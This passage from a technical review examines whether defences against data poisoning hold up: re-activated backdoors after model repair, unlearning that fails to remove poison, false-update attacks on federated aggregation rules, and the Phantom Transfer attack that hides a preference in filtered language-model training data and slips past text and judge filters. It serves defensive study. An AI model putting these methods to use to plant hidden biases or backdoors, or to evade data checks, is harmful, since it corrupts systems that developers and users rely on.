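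Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested six methods that repair a model by training it further. Their main experiments include no pruning method, so the results below provide little evidence about pruning. They used seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%, and gave the defender clean images equal to 5% of the training set. In two of the attacks, the attacker also controlled the training. The table gives average attack success rates, first for the original trigger and then for versions of it that the attacker altered after the repair.

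| Repair | Original trigger | Altered, with full access to the model | Altered, with queries only | Altered, using the attacker's own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | | | |
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% | |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

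The table leaves out one published figure, for FT-SAM in the last column, because the paper's results there are identical to its results for i-BAU with full access across all seven attacks. This looks like a copying error.

Two of the six repairs failed even against the original triggers. Neural Cleanse, which trains the model to ignore any trigger its search finds, left four of the seven backdoors with unchanged success rates, all above 97%. NAD reduced the success rates of two of those four, LF and SSBA, only to 75% and 71%. These are failures to generalise, because the attacks did not adapt to the repairs. The other four repairs reduced the average success rate of the original triggers to below 7%.

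### Are the backdoors dormant?

Zhu, Liang and Wu argue that even the better repairs leave the backdoor in the model, where it no longer responds to the original trigger. To measure how much of it is left, they first find the neurons in the backdoored model whose activity changes most when the trigger appears. They then show triggered pictures to the repaired model and compare the activity of the same neurons with that in the backdoored model. They do the same for a model that never had a backdoor. The result is

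$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity to the backdoored model in layer $l$, with 1 for identical activity. A clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. If the similarity in some layer is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer contributes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

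Many repaired models scored high even though the original trigger almost never worked on them. Some of their similarity to the backdoored model may just come from starting with its weights, whereas the clean model was trained separately. But for most attacks, repaired models with higher scores were also easier to attack again, which makes the score more convincing. A defender can't use it as a safety check, because computing it requires the trigger and both comparison models.

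To reactivate a backdoor, the attacker looks for one small change to the trigger that works on many pictures. An attacker with full access to the repaired model can follow its gradient. One who can only query the model can try random changes and keep those that bring its scores closer to the target class, using up to 10,000 queries per picture. An attacker with no access to the repaired model during the search can repair their own copy of the backdoored model in several ways and look for a change that works on all the repaired copies. Zhu, Liang and Wu used three repairs to find the change and tested it on three others, so the attacker didn't need to know which repair the victim had used.

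All three methods adapt the trigger after the repair and leave the training data unchanged. They don't help an attacker who plants a backdoor but can later submit only the original trigger.

The most important experiment for judging the claim is a control in which Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attack on clean models. Any network is vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes, so an altered trigger might work even on a model that never had a backdoor.

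| Network and dataset | Full access: clean model | Full access: repaired model | Queries: clean model | Queries: repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack works almost as well on a clean model, which has no backdoor to reactivate, as on a repaired one. The success rate is 9 percentage points higher on repaired models with full access and 3 points higher with queries. Most of the damage in the earlier table, which used the same kind of network and dataset, therefore comes from neural networks' ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples. On Tiny ImageNet the differences are 31 and 27 points, which is much better evidence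 that the repairs leave part of the backdoor in place. Four of the repairs nearly always disable the original trigger, which is what their designers measured, but a repaired model is still easier to attack than a clean one.

Adding random noise to every query didn't reliably stop the altered trigger. At the strongest setting, the noise cut the clean accuracy of models repaired with FT-SAM to 70%, and the trigger still worked 75% of the time.

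### Unlearning poison that the defender has found

If a company identifies the poisoned examples after training, it can delete them and retrain from scratch, but this is expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is meant to adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples. Most unlearning methods come from privacy research, where the goal is to remove a person's data at their request.

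Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They made the task easy by giving each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method removed the effects of every kind of poison.

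Repair methods varied widely in how well they undid indiscriminate poisoning on CIFAR-10. With 1,250 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the training set, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 89.2% after retraining without them. The simplest method, which continues training on the remaining data, raised accuracy to 86.7%, recovering about 87% of the loss with a tenth of the computation of retraining. SCRUB, a more elaborate method, reached 84.2%. Continuing to train only the last few layers reduced accuracy to 63.8%, and gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, reduced it to chance level.

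Continued training did much worse against targeted poison, which usually kept working even when the model's general accuracy was good. Gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but had no similar success with GPT-2. A company that checked only clean accuracy after unlearning could easily miss a targeted attack.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also wanted a more sensitive test for traces of the deleted data. They added random noise $\xi$ to some training pictures and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they took the gradient $g$ of the model's error with respect to the pixels of each original picture, and calculated

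$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\epsilon$ is here the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has never trained on the noise, $I$ averages 0. If it has, the average is above 0, because training leaves a faint imprint of the noise in the model. The noise hardly affects accuracy, so it works as a tracer. Most of the unlearning methods had passed the usual privacy test, which checks whether the model's error on a deleted example is suspiciously low. With the tracer, none of them matched a model retrained from scratch in every experiment.

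None of these poisons was designed to counter an unlearning method. The targeted and indiscriminate poisons came from existing attacks, and the noise was meant to reveal leftover traces. The unlearning methods therefore failed to generalise from privacy to poisoning even without an adaptive attack, which could do more damage.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. In simple linear models built on the classifier's features, removing poisoned examples required a larger change to the model than removing the same number of random clean ones. The change was also almost at right angles to the direction in which further training on clean data moves the model, so even long training may not undo the poison.

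A defender will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, even retraining from scratch without 80% of the manipulated examples failed, because the new model learned the same behaviour from the remaining 20%. A method called SSD, which weakens the parts of a network that matter most to the listed examples, removed a simple patch backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed a version of SSD for incomplete lists and report that it reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7 to 1.4 percentage points. But SSD was also one of the eight methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success against a patch doesn't carry over to every kind of poison. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that results varied considerably with the type of attack and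 its settings.

In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld designed poisoned data to exploit unlearning. They targeted a certified method that estimates how far its quick update may be from full retraining and retrains from scratch once the estimate passes a threshold. As *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains, the attacker chooses data whose deletion makes this estimate as large as possible. Each deletion request is then more likely to trigger full retraining. The method still removes the data, but the defender loses the computational savings that were the reason for using it.

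## Do defences for federated learning hold up?

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without handing over their data. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its phone keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it for credit scoring. In each round, a server sends the current model to some or all of the participants. Each of them trains the model briefly on their own data and returns an update, which lists how much each parameter changed. The server then combines the updates and adjusts the model.

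The server never sees the training data, so it can't filter them. A malicious participant can either poison their own data and then train as instructed, or send a false update made up of any numbers they like. An attacker has to control a phone's software to send a false update, but can poison its data just by changing what is stored there. A false update isn't strictly data poisoning, but most attacks on federated defences use one because it can do more damage.

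If the server averages the updates, a single false update can ruin the model. With 100 participants, an attacker who sends −1,000 for a parameter moves the average by about −10. Researchers have therefore proposed robust aggregation rules, which combine the updates in ways meant to limit the influence of a few extreme ones.

### Rules for combining updates

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both combine the participants' values for each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median uses the middle value. The trimmed mean removes the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest values and averages the rest, where $\beta$ is at least the number of malicious participants that the server expects.

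Krum compares whole updates. If there are $m$ participants and at most $c$ are malicious, each update $w_i$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m-c-2$ updates closest to $w_i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. Multi-Krum picks several updates in this way and averages them. Bulyan picks a set of updates with Krum and then applies a form of the trimmed mean.

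All these rules come with proofs, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that the proofs may depend on assumptions that are often false in practice. The rules also all assume that malicious updates lie far from honest ones.

### Small shifts in the same direction

Suppose five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter. The server drops any update more than 0.5 from the median of everything it receives, then averages the rest. If two attackers each send −10, the server drops both updates and the average stays at 1.0. If they each send 0.5, the server keeps both and the average falls to 0.857. The attackers can repeat this in every round.

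In this example the model still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. Later in training, the honest updates become smaller but still disagree with one another. If they are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their average is 0.1. Two attackers who send −0.4 are within 0.5 of the median, which is now 0, and they bring the average down to −0.043, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Most robust rules limit the distance between the combined update and the honest average, but don't ensure that both point in the same direction. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this weakness.

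Attackers can also influence the output of the standard rules in the first example. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.9 whether the attackers send −10 or 0.5. The trimmed mean with $\beta=2$ also falls to 0.9, because it removes the two highest honest values along with the attackers' two. If both attackers send 0.81, Krum selects that value, because each copy has the other copy and an honest value of 0.8 as neighbours. The attackers' value lies within the honest range, so a test for extreme values couldn't exclude it.

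### Three attacks with false updates

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far attackers can shift each parameter without standing out. It assumes that honest values follow a bell curve, whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the attackers can estimate from their own data. If 24 of 50 participants are attackers, they need two honest values above their own to form a majority. By the paper's calculation, two honest values will probably lie above $\mu+1.75\sigma$, so if every attacker sends exactly that value, it is likely to become the median.

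Baruch and colleagues used a smaller share of attackers in their experiments, at most 12 of 51. By the same formula, 12 attackers could move each parameter by only about 0.6 standard deviations and still expect to control the median. In the experiments, the attackers moved each parameter by 1 to 1.5 standard deviations and still did serious damage.

With 20% of participants malicious, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. These must be relative losses, because the model was only 59.6% accurate without an attack. Krum's model therefore ended up at about 20%. Plain averaging lost only 28%, because it diluted the false updates with all the honest ones, but it is still unsafe, since one attacker who sends huge numbers can destroy the model.

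Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor when 24% of participants were malicious. Under the three robust rules, the trigger worked on 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on clean images fell to between 52% and 56%. The attackers sent the same kind of small shift whichever rule the server used, so they only had to know the assumption the rules shared.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed one attack for Krum and another for the median and the trimmed mean. They used 100 participants, of whom 20 were malicious. In every round, the attackers estimate which way the honest participants will move each parameter and push it the other way. Against Krum, one attacker sends

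$$w' = w-\lambda s,$$

where $w$ is the current model and $s$ contains a 1 for each parameter that would otherwise rise and a −1 for each that would fall. The attacker searches for a large $\lambda$ at which Krum still picks $w'$, and the other 19 send near-copies to lower its score. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attackers send values just beyond the most extreme honest ones, on the harmful side. The trimmed mean then removes honest values from the other end, as in the example above.

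The table shows the resulting error rates for neural networks on MNIST and on CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. The fourth column is for attackers who know only the data on their own devices, and the last is for attackers who know the data on every device.

| Dataset and rule | No attack | Flipped labels in the attackers' data | False updates, own data known | False updates, all data known |
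|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17% | 17% | 57% | 63% |

False updates did much more damage than flipped labels in every row. Fang and colleagues also tried a more advanced data-poisoning attack on a simpler model. Generating the attack's 240 examples took ten days on a graphics processor. The attack raised the error from 10% to 16% in ordinary training, but by no more than two percentage points under any of the three rules.

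Knowing the aggregation rule helped the attackers considerably. False updates designed for Krum raised the error under Krum from 14% to 70%, but raised it under the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%. Updates designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. The attacks became effective only when more than 10% to 15% of the participants were malicious.

Fang and colleagues tested a defence that rejects updates if they increase the model's loss on 100 trusted examples. Under attack, it cut the trimmed mean's error from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack, but cut Krum's only from 72% to 58%. The attackers had not designed their updates to pass this check, so the trimmed mean may do worse against attackers who do.

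Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 attack, from *Manipulating the Byzantine*, also uses false updates. The attackers choose a harmful direction $\omega$ to suit the dataset and add as much of it as they can to the honest average:

$$w'_{\text{update}}=\bar w_{\text{honest}}+\gamma\,\omega.$$

Attackers who know the server's rule look for the largest $\gamma$ that gets past it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe a version that instead uses a general limit, under which the false update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Honest updates differ from their average in many directions, so their differences mostly cancel, while the attackers' differences add up because they all push in the same direction.

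### How many participants can an attacker control?

The same two researchers, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, then questioned whether such attacks matter in practice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), which they wrote with two researchers at Google, points out that the leading attacks assume control of up to 25% of participants. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

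An attacker could buy phones for about 25 dollars each and break into their software, rent an existing network of hacked devices, or hijack a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of the phones, but could probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against an attacker who controls the server. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of participants, or send false updates from at most 0.01%. For the keyboard, those limits are still a million phones and 100,000 phones respectively.

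Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares with 1,000 to 34,000 participants, of whom the server picked 25 or 50 in each round. The attackers knew the server's rule but could see only the data on their own devices. To make a false update, they trained the model to do worse and then scaled the result to do the most damage the rule allowed. The test was therefore adaptive, and the researchers report that their attacks were stronger than the earlier ones.

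Within the realistic limits, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point under Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and a much simpler rule called norm-bounding. Norm-bounding shrinks any update longer than a set length to that length, then averages all the updates. It needs little more computation than plain averaging, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates. Even with 1% of participants malicious, most drops in accuracy were below one point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with false updates from 0.1% of participants, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5% under norm-bounding.

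The more elaborate rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. With 1,000 participants whose data differed, a CIFAR-10 model reached 86.6% with plain averaging or norm-bounding, 81.1% with Bulyan and 46.9% with Krum. When 10% of participants were malicious, the trimmed mean did worse than norm-bounding on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. These results fit with Fang and colleagues' finding that their attacks needed to control more than 10% of participants. The main disagreement between the two papers is whether an attacker could control that many.

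Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and call plain averaging highly robust in practice, but their evidence is weaker. Their paper gives inconsistent figures for FEMNIST. In the introduction, false updates from 0.01% of participants lower accuracy by 10 percentage points, but in a later section the drop is about 2 points. When 0.1% of participants contribute poisoned data, the drop is 2 points in the introduction and 5 in the later section.

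They also measure damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. They report that under plain averaging, one false update stops the model from learning anything more. With three malicious participants among 34,000 and 50 picked per round, the chance that the server picks at least one within 500 rounds is almost 90%. Most training runs would therefore fail at some point, and the reported accuracy would come from an earlier round. A server that noticed the failure could go back to the earlier model. The results for the three robust rules don't depend on this, because those rules limit what a single false update can do.

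The realistic limits are percentages of participants, but an attacker pays per device, so reaching a given percentage costs less in a smaller system. In a system with 5,000 participants, 10% is 500 phones, which would cost $12,500 at Shejwalkar and colleagues' price. Fang and colleagues argue that an attacker can also register fake devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service keeps these out, and say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it adopts federated learning. Their argument is convincing for a huge service with well-protected registration, but much less so for a small or open one.

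Shejwalkar and colleagues treat groups of companies separately. Up to 100 banks or hospitals might train a model together, all taking part in every round. The researchers consider false updates unlikely here because a dishonest member would risk breach of contract or prosecution, and an outsider would have to stay inside a professionally run system for a long time. In their tests with 50 organisations, poisoned data from a small share of the organisations' customers had no effect, even with plain averaging.

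All these tests concern indiscriminate attacks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a backdoor may need fewer malicious participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simply flipping labels can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, even though it can't lower a model's overall accuracy. Their results therefore don't show that norm-bounding would stop a backdoor planted by a realistic share of participants.

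### An attacker who gets feedback

McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, tested a backdoor attack called CHAMP with ten participants, one of them malicious. The attacker doesn't know the server's rule or see anyone else's update, but receives the new model in every round. To learn what a backdoor looks like from the outside, they train small models with and without one. They then examine each new model for signs that their last update got through, and train the next update to minimise

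$$\mathcal L_{\text{poison}}+\alpha_t\,\mathcal L_{\text{distance}}.$$

The first term is low when the trigger works, and the second is low when the update stays close to the current model. The weight $\alpha_t$ is 1 minus the estimated success over the last few rounds. If the server seems to be rejecting the updates, $\alpha_t$ rises and the attacker keeps them closer to the current model, but if they are getting through, $\alpha_t$ falls and the attacker poisons more aggressively.

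The table gives the attack success rates for ordinary data poisoning and for CHAMP.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, plain poisoning | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, plain poisoning | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| DAI | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| RLR | 29.9% | 99.8% | 26.2% | 97.4% |
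| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| RFA | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| FoolsGold | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

McGaughey and colleagues report that CHAMP gains an average of 47 percentage points over plain poisoning, but most of that gain comes from the first five rules. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and DAI choose which updates to accept, and they looked almost perfect against plain poisoning. Against the median and the trimmed mean, CHAMP did slightly worse than plain poisoning on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. RFA and FoolsGold had already failed against plain poisoning, so CHAMP could add little.

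Plain poisoning succeeded 51% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the server simply averaged the updates, so a server that used Krum was worse off against CHAMP than one with no defence. Krum applies a single update without averaging it with others, so an attacker whose update it selects determines the whole change to the model in that round.

CHAMP's figures also somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do without knowing which rule was in use, because McGaughey and colleagues tried three distance measures and reported the best one for each rule. With cosine similarity, the attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time against Krum on CIFAR-10. With Huber loss, it succeeded every time against Krum but only 34% of the time against FoolsGold, which is less than plain poisoning. The comparison with plain poisoning also doesn't show whether CHAMP improves on the older adaptive attacks.

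One malicious participant in ten is a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates from phones. CHAMP is more relevant to small groups of organisations, if one of them is willing to cheat. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack whose malicious participants don't have to work together, and *EnCAgg* (2026) presents a defence that clusters updates to resist attacks that change over time.

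### Turning false updates into poisoned data

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, poisoned data did far less damage than false updates. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, suspected that this was partly because data poisoners usually have to prepare everything in advance. They let the attacker add new poisoned pictures at every step of training. Their attacker has full knowledge of the current model and a separate set of similar data. It first calculates a harmful gradient, for instance with Baruch and colleagues' method, then searches for pictures and labels that would produce nearly the same gradient. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers and the model has many more parameters.

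With plain averaging of gradients and the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, 1% poisoned data made three of four training runs collapse. By comparison, Lu and colleagues' earlier attack, which used 3% poison prepared in advance, lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by less than six percentage points. When Bouaziz and colleagues used Multi-Krum to combine the gradients, 5% poison still greatly reduced accuracy, and the rule accepted 91% of the poisoned examples. Multi-Krum nevertheless made the model more robust overall, since the poison it accepted didn't always do much harm.

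The attack was much weaker against Adam, a common training method that rescales the gradients. With 20% poison, the model's best accuracy fell only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, although the model took up to 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with 4 without an attack. Sending false gradients directly reduced the same model to chance level when they made up only 1% of the contributions. Restricting the poison to pictures that closely resembled real ones also weakened the attack.

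Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now, because few attackers could see the model and add data at every step. A participant in federated learning receives the model in each round. But Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone who can read it on a phone must already have broken into the device, and could then send false updates directly. The attack by Bouaziz and colleagues would be more useful against a system that accepts training examples from outsiders, but not model updates, and lets them see the model during training.

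## Do defences for language-model training data hold up?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text (pre-training). They then train it on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning), and often on preference data, which record which of two answers a person or another model rated higher. An attacker can poison the data at any of these stages, for instance by putting up web pages that the developer will scrape, publishing a set of instruction-tuning examples for others to download, or working as one of the people who compare answers.

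A company can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small dataset. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe four routes of attack at this stage: poisoned examples, altered model weights, tampered adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and services that fine-tune a model on whatever data a customer uploads. They tested attacks against defences designed for a different phase and found that the defences rarely worked. A company that checks its training examples carefully can still download an adapter that contains a backdoor.

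### Checks on the text

The simplest check on a text dataset counts words. For each word $w$, the defender compares the number of times it occurs in the suspect dataset with the number in a trusted reference dataset:

$$r(w)=\frac{\text{count}_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{\max\big(1,\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(w)\big)}.$$

If an attacker puts an invented trigger word into 500 examples and the word never appears in the reference, its ratio is 500, while common words stay near 1. The defender removes examples containing words with very high ratios.

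A defender can also have a language model judge whether each example looks suspicious, or have it paraphrase every example, which might destroy the poison without anyone having to find it. Representation filters such as Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, which look for examples that a network represents unusually, also work on text. After training, an auditor can question the model.

### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

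In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to get past checks on the training data. It builds on a 2025 finding called subliminal learning. A model instructed to love owls wrote strings of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. This seemed to work only if both models started from the same base model, and few companies would fine-tune a model on strings of numbers.

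Draganov and colleagues had a "teacher" model answer all 52,000 requests in Alpaca, a public dataset, after instructing it to be concise and to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, including words like "Parliament" and "sterling". A second language model, given a description of how the attack worked, rated each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment towards the target, and they deleted any answer that scored above zero even once.

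The result looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. One question is what 15 degrees Celsius is in Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°". Another is what an API is, and the answer is "A software intermediary."

The teachers were Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four "student" models on the answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean answers almost never did, while those trained on poisoned answers did so far more often in nearly every combination, even when the teacher and student came from different companies. The main exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target,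 perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not play the part.

### What the filters caught

Draganov and colleagues applied eleven treatments to the poisoned data, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The word-frequency check and the language-model judge each came in two versions. The basic version used no information about the attack, while the "oracle" version used far more than a real defender could expect to have. The oracle word-frequency check had a clean dataset made in exactly the same way as the poisoned one. The oracle judge's instructions named the target and the teacher, explained the method and included examples of overt poison.

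The table shows the share of examples that each check flagged. The older attacks are a backdoor with the trigger word "BadMagick" and two datasets that change a model's behaviour through harmless-looking facts, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes.

| Dataset | Version of the checks | Flagged by word frequency | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMagick backdoor | Basic | 100% | 100% |
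| Facts about Hitler | Oracle | 100% | 100% |
| Israeli dishes | Oracle | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean answers (false alarms) | Basic | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The checks were reasonable and worked on older attacks, except for the word count on Israeli dishes. On Phantom Transfer, the basic judge flagged a smaller share of the poisoned answers than of the clean ones. The word-frequency check mostly picked up irrelevant features, such as code formatting.

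Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks from 2025 that hide information in an agreed code. For each attack, an oracle judge with the codebook caught all 1,035 coded examples and wrongly flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. A real defender would not have the codebook.

The oracle judge's poor result on Phantom Transfer is not very surprising, because the attackers had already run a similar judge over the data and deleted whatever it flagged. The attack is adaptive in that it uses this kind of defence to make the poison. Most of what the oracle judge still flagged in the UK dataset had British vocabulary or subjects. It removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love", and a correct answer about who wrote *Jane Eyre*.

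### Why single examples give so little away

As a made-up example, suppose a harmless phrase appears in 50% of an ordinary teacher model's answers and 52% of a pro-British teacher model's answers. A filter that deletes every answer containing the phrase would remove 50% of the clean answers and 52% of the poisoned ones, which is hardly better than deleting answers at random.

Over the whole dataset the same difference is obvious. In 52,000 answers, the phrase would occur about 27,040 times instead of 26,000, and chance would typically move the count by only about 114. In general, if the phrase has frequency $p$ in clean answers and $p+\delta$ in poisoned ones, the difference across $n$ answers, measured in units of chance variation, is roughly

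$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This is 0.04 for one answer and about 9 for 52,000. Fine-tuning adds up small adjustments from every example, so the student can learn a bias that no reader could detect in any single example.

In principle, a defender could also compare whole datasets, but they would need to know which features to count and have a clean dataset produced in the same way. Even then, the comparison would show only that something was wrong with the dataset, not which examples to delete.

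Nobody yet knows which features carry the preference in Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations during pre-training, so faint patterns of wording point to the same target in all of them. They also made datasets by steering the teacher, which means changing its internal activity directly, and left in the answers that openly praised the target. In most settings, students trained on these datasets named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time. The preference therefore transferred less well through open praise than through poison with every visible trace removed, a result the researchers call confusing.

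### What was left after the defences

The table shows the share of questions that the student answered with the target after being trained on data from the Gemma-3 teacher. The "before" figure is the result when a random 10% of that data was deleted.

| Student and target | 10% deleted at random | Oracle word frequency | Oracle judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 80% | 66% | 44% |
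| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 52% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 84% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 57% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, UK | 36% | 34% | 32% | 52% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because with 50 questions a rate near 50% typically varies by about 7 percentage points by chance. Draganov and colleagues also report a broader count that accepts closely related answers, such as Bush or Coolidge for Reagan. This count should never be lower than the narrow one, but for Reagan on GPT-4.1 after paraphrasing it was 44% against 60%, presumably because the two counts come from separate rounds of answers.

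The effect of paraphrasing is too large to be chance, though Draganov and colleagues call it marginal. On GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing more than halved the success rate for three of the four targets. Averaged over the targets, the rate fell from 60% to about 33% on that model and from 57% to 39% on GPT-4.1. Paraphrasing is therefore a partial defence, but it faced a fixed attack, because nobody had tuned the poison to survive it. The paraphraser may also have had little text to change. When the answer is "Charlotte Bronte", it can only produce something like "By Charlotte Bronte."

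Overall, four filters that flag unusual representations did no better than random deletion. GPT-4.1 Mini named the target between 30% and 82% of the time after Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, Activation Clustering or Isolation Forest (which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest), compared with 36% to 78% after random deletion. But these filters had almost no chance of working in this test, because they are designed to find a minority of examples that differ from a clean majority. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so whatever remained after filtering was too. A fair test would mix in clean answers, which would also weaken the attack.

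The remaining defence was a small language model trained to recognise real poison for these same four targets. It cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini from 59% to 0% for Stalin and from 66% to 34% for Catholicism, but made less difference for Reagan and none for the UK. Some individual examples must therefore contain a signal that a detector can use, at least when it has been trained on poison for the same target, but a real defender would not know the target in advance.

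### How much poison the attack needs

Someone who supplies a company with an entire instruction dataset could poison all of it, but a person who contributes a few examples to a shared dataset could poison only those few, so it matters how the attack weakens as the poison rate falls.

Draganov and colleagues tested this with Catholicism as the target and Gemma-3 as the student. They put between 1,000 and 5,000 poisoned examples into datasets of 5,000 or 10,000. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples, with 2,000 among 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The lowest share in this experiment was 10%, well above the 1% or 5% usual in backdoor research.

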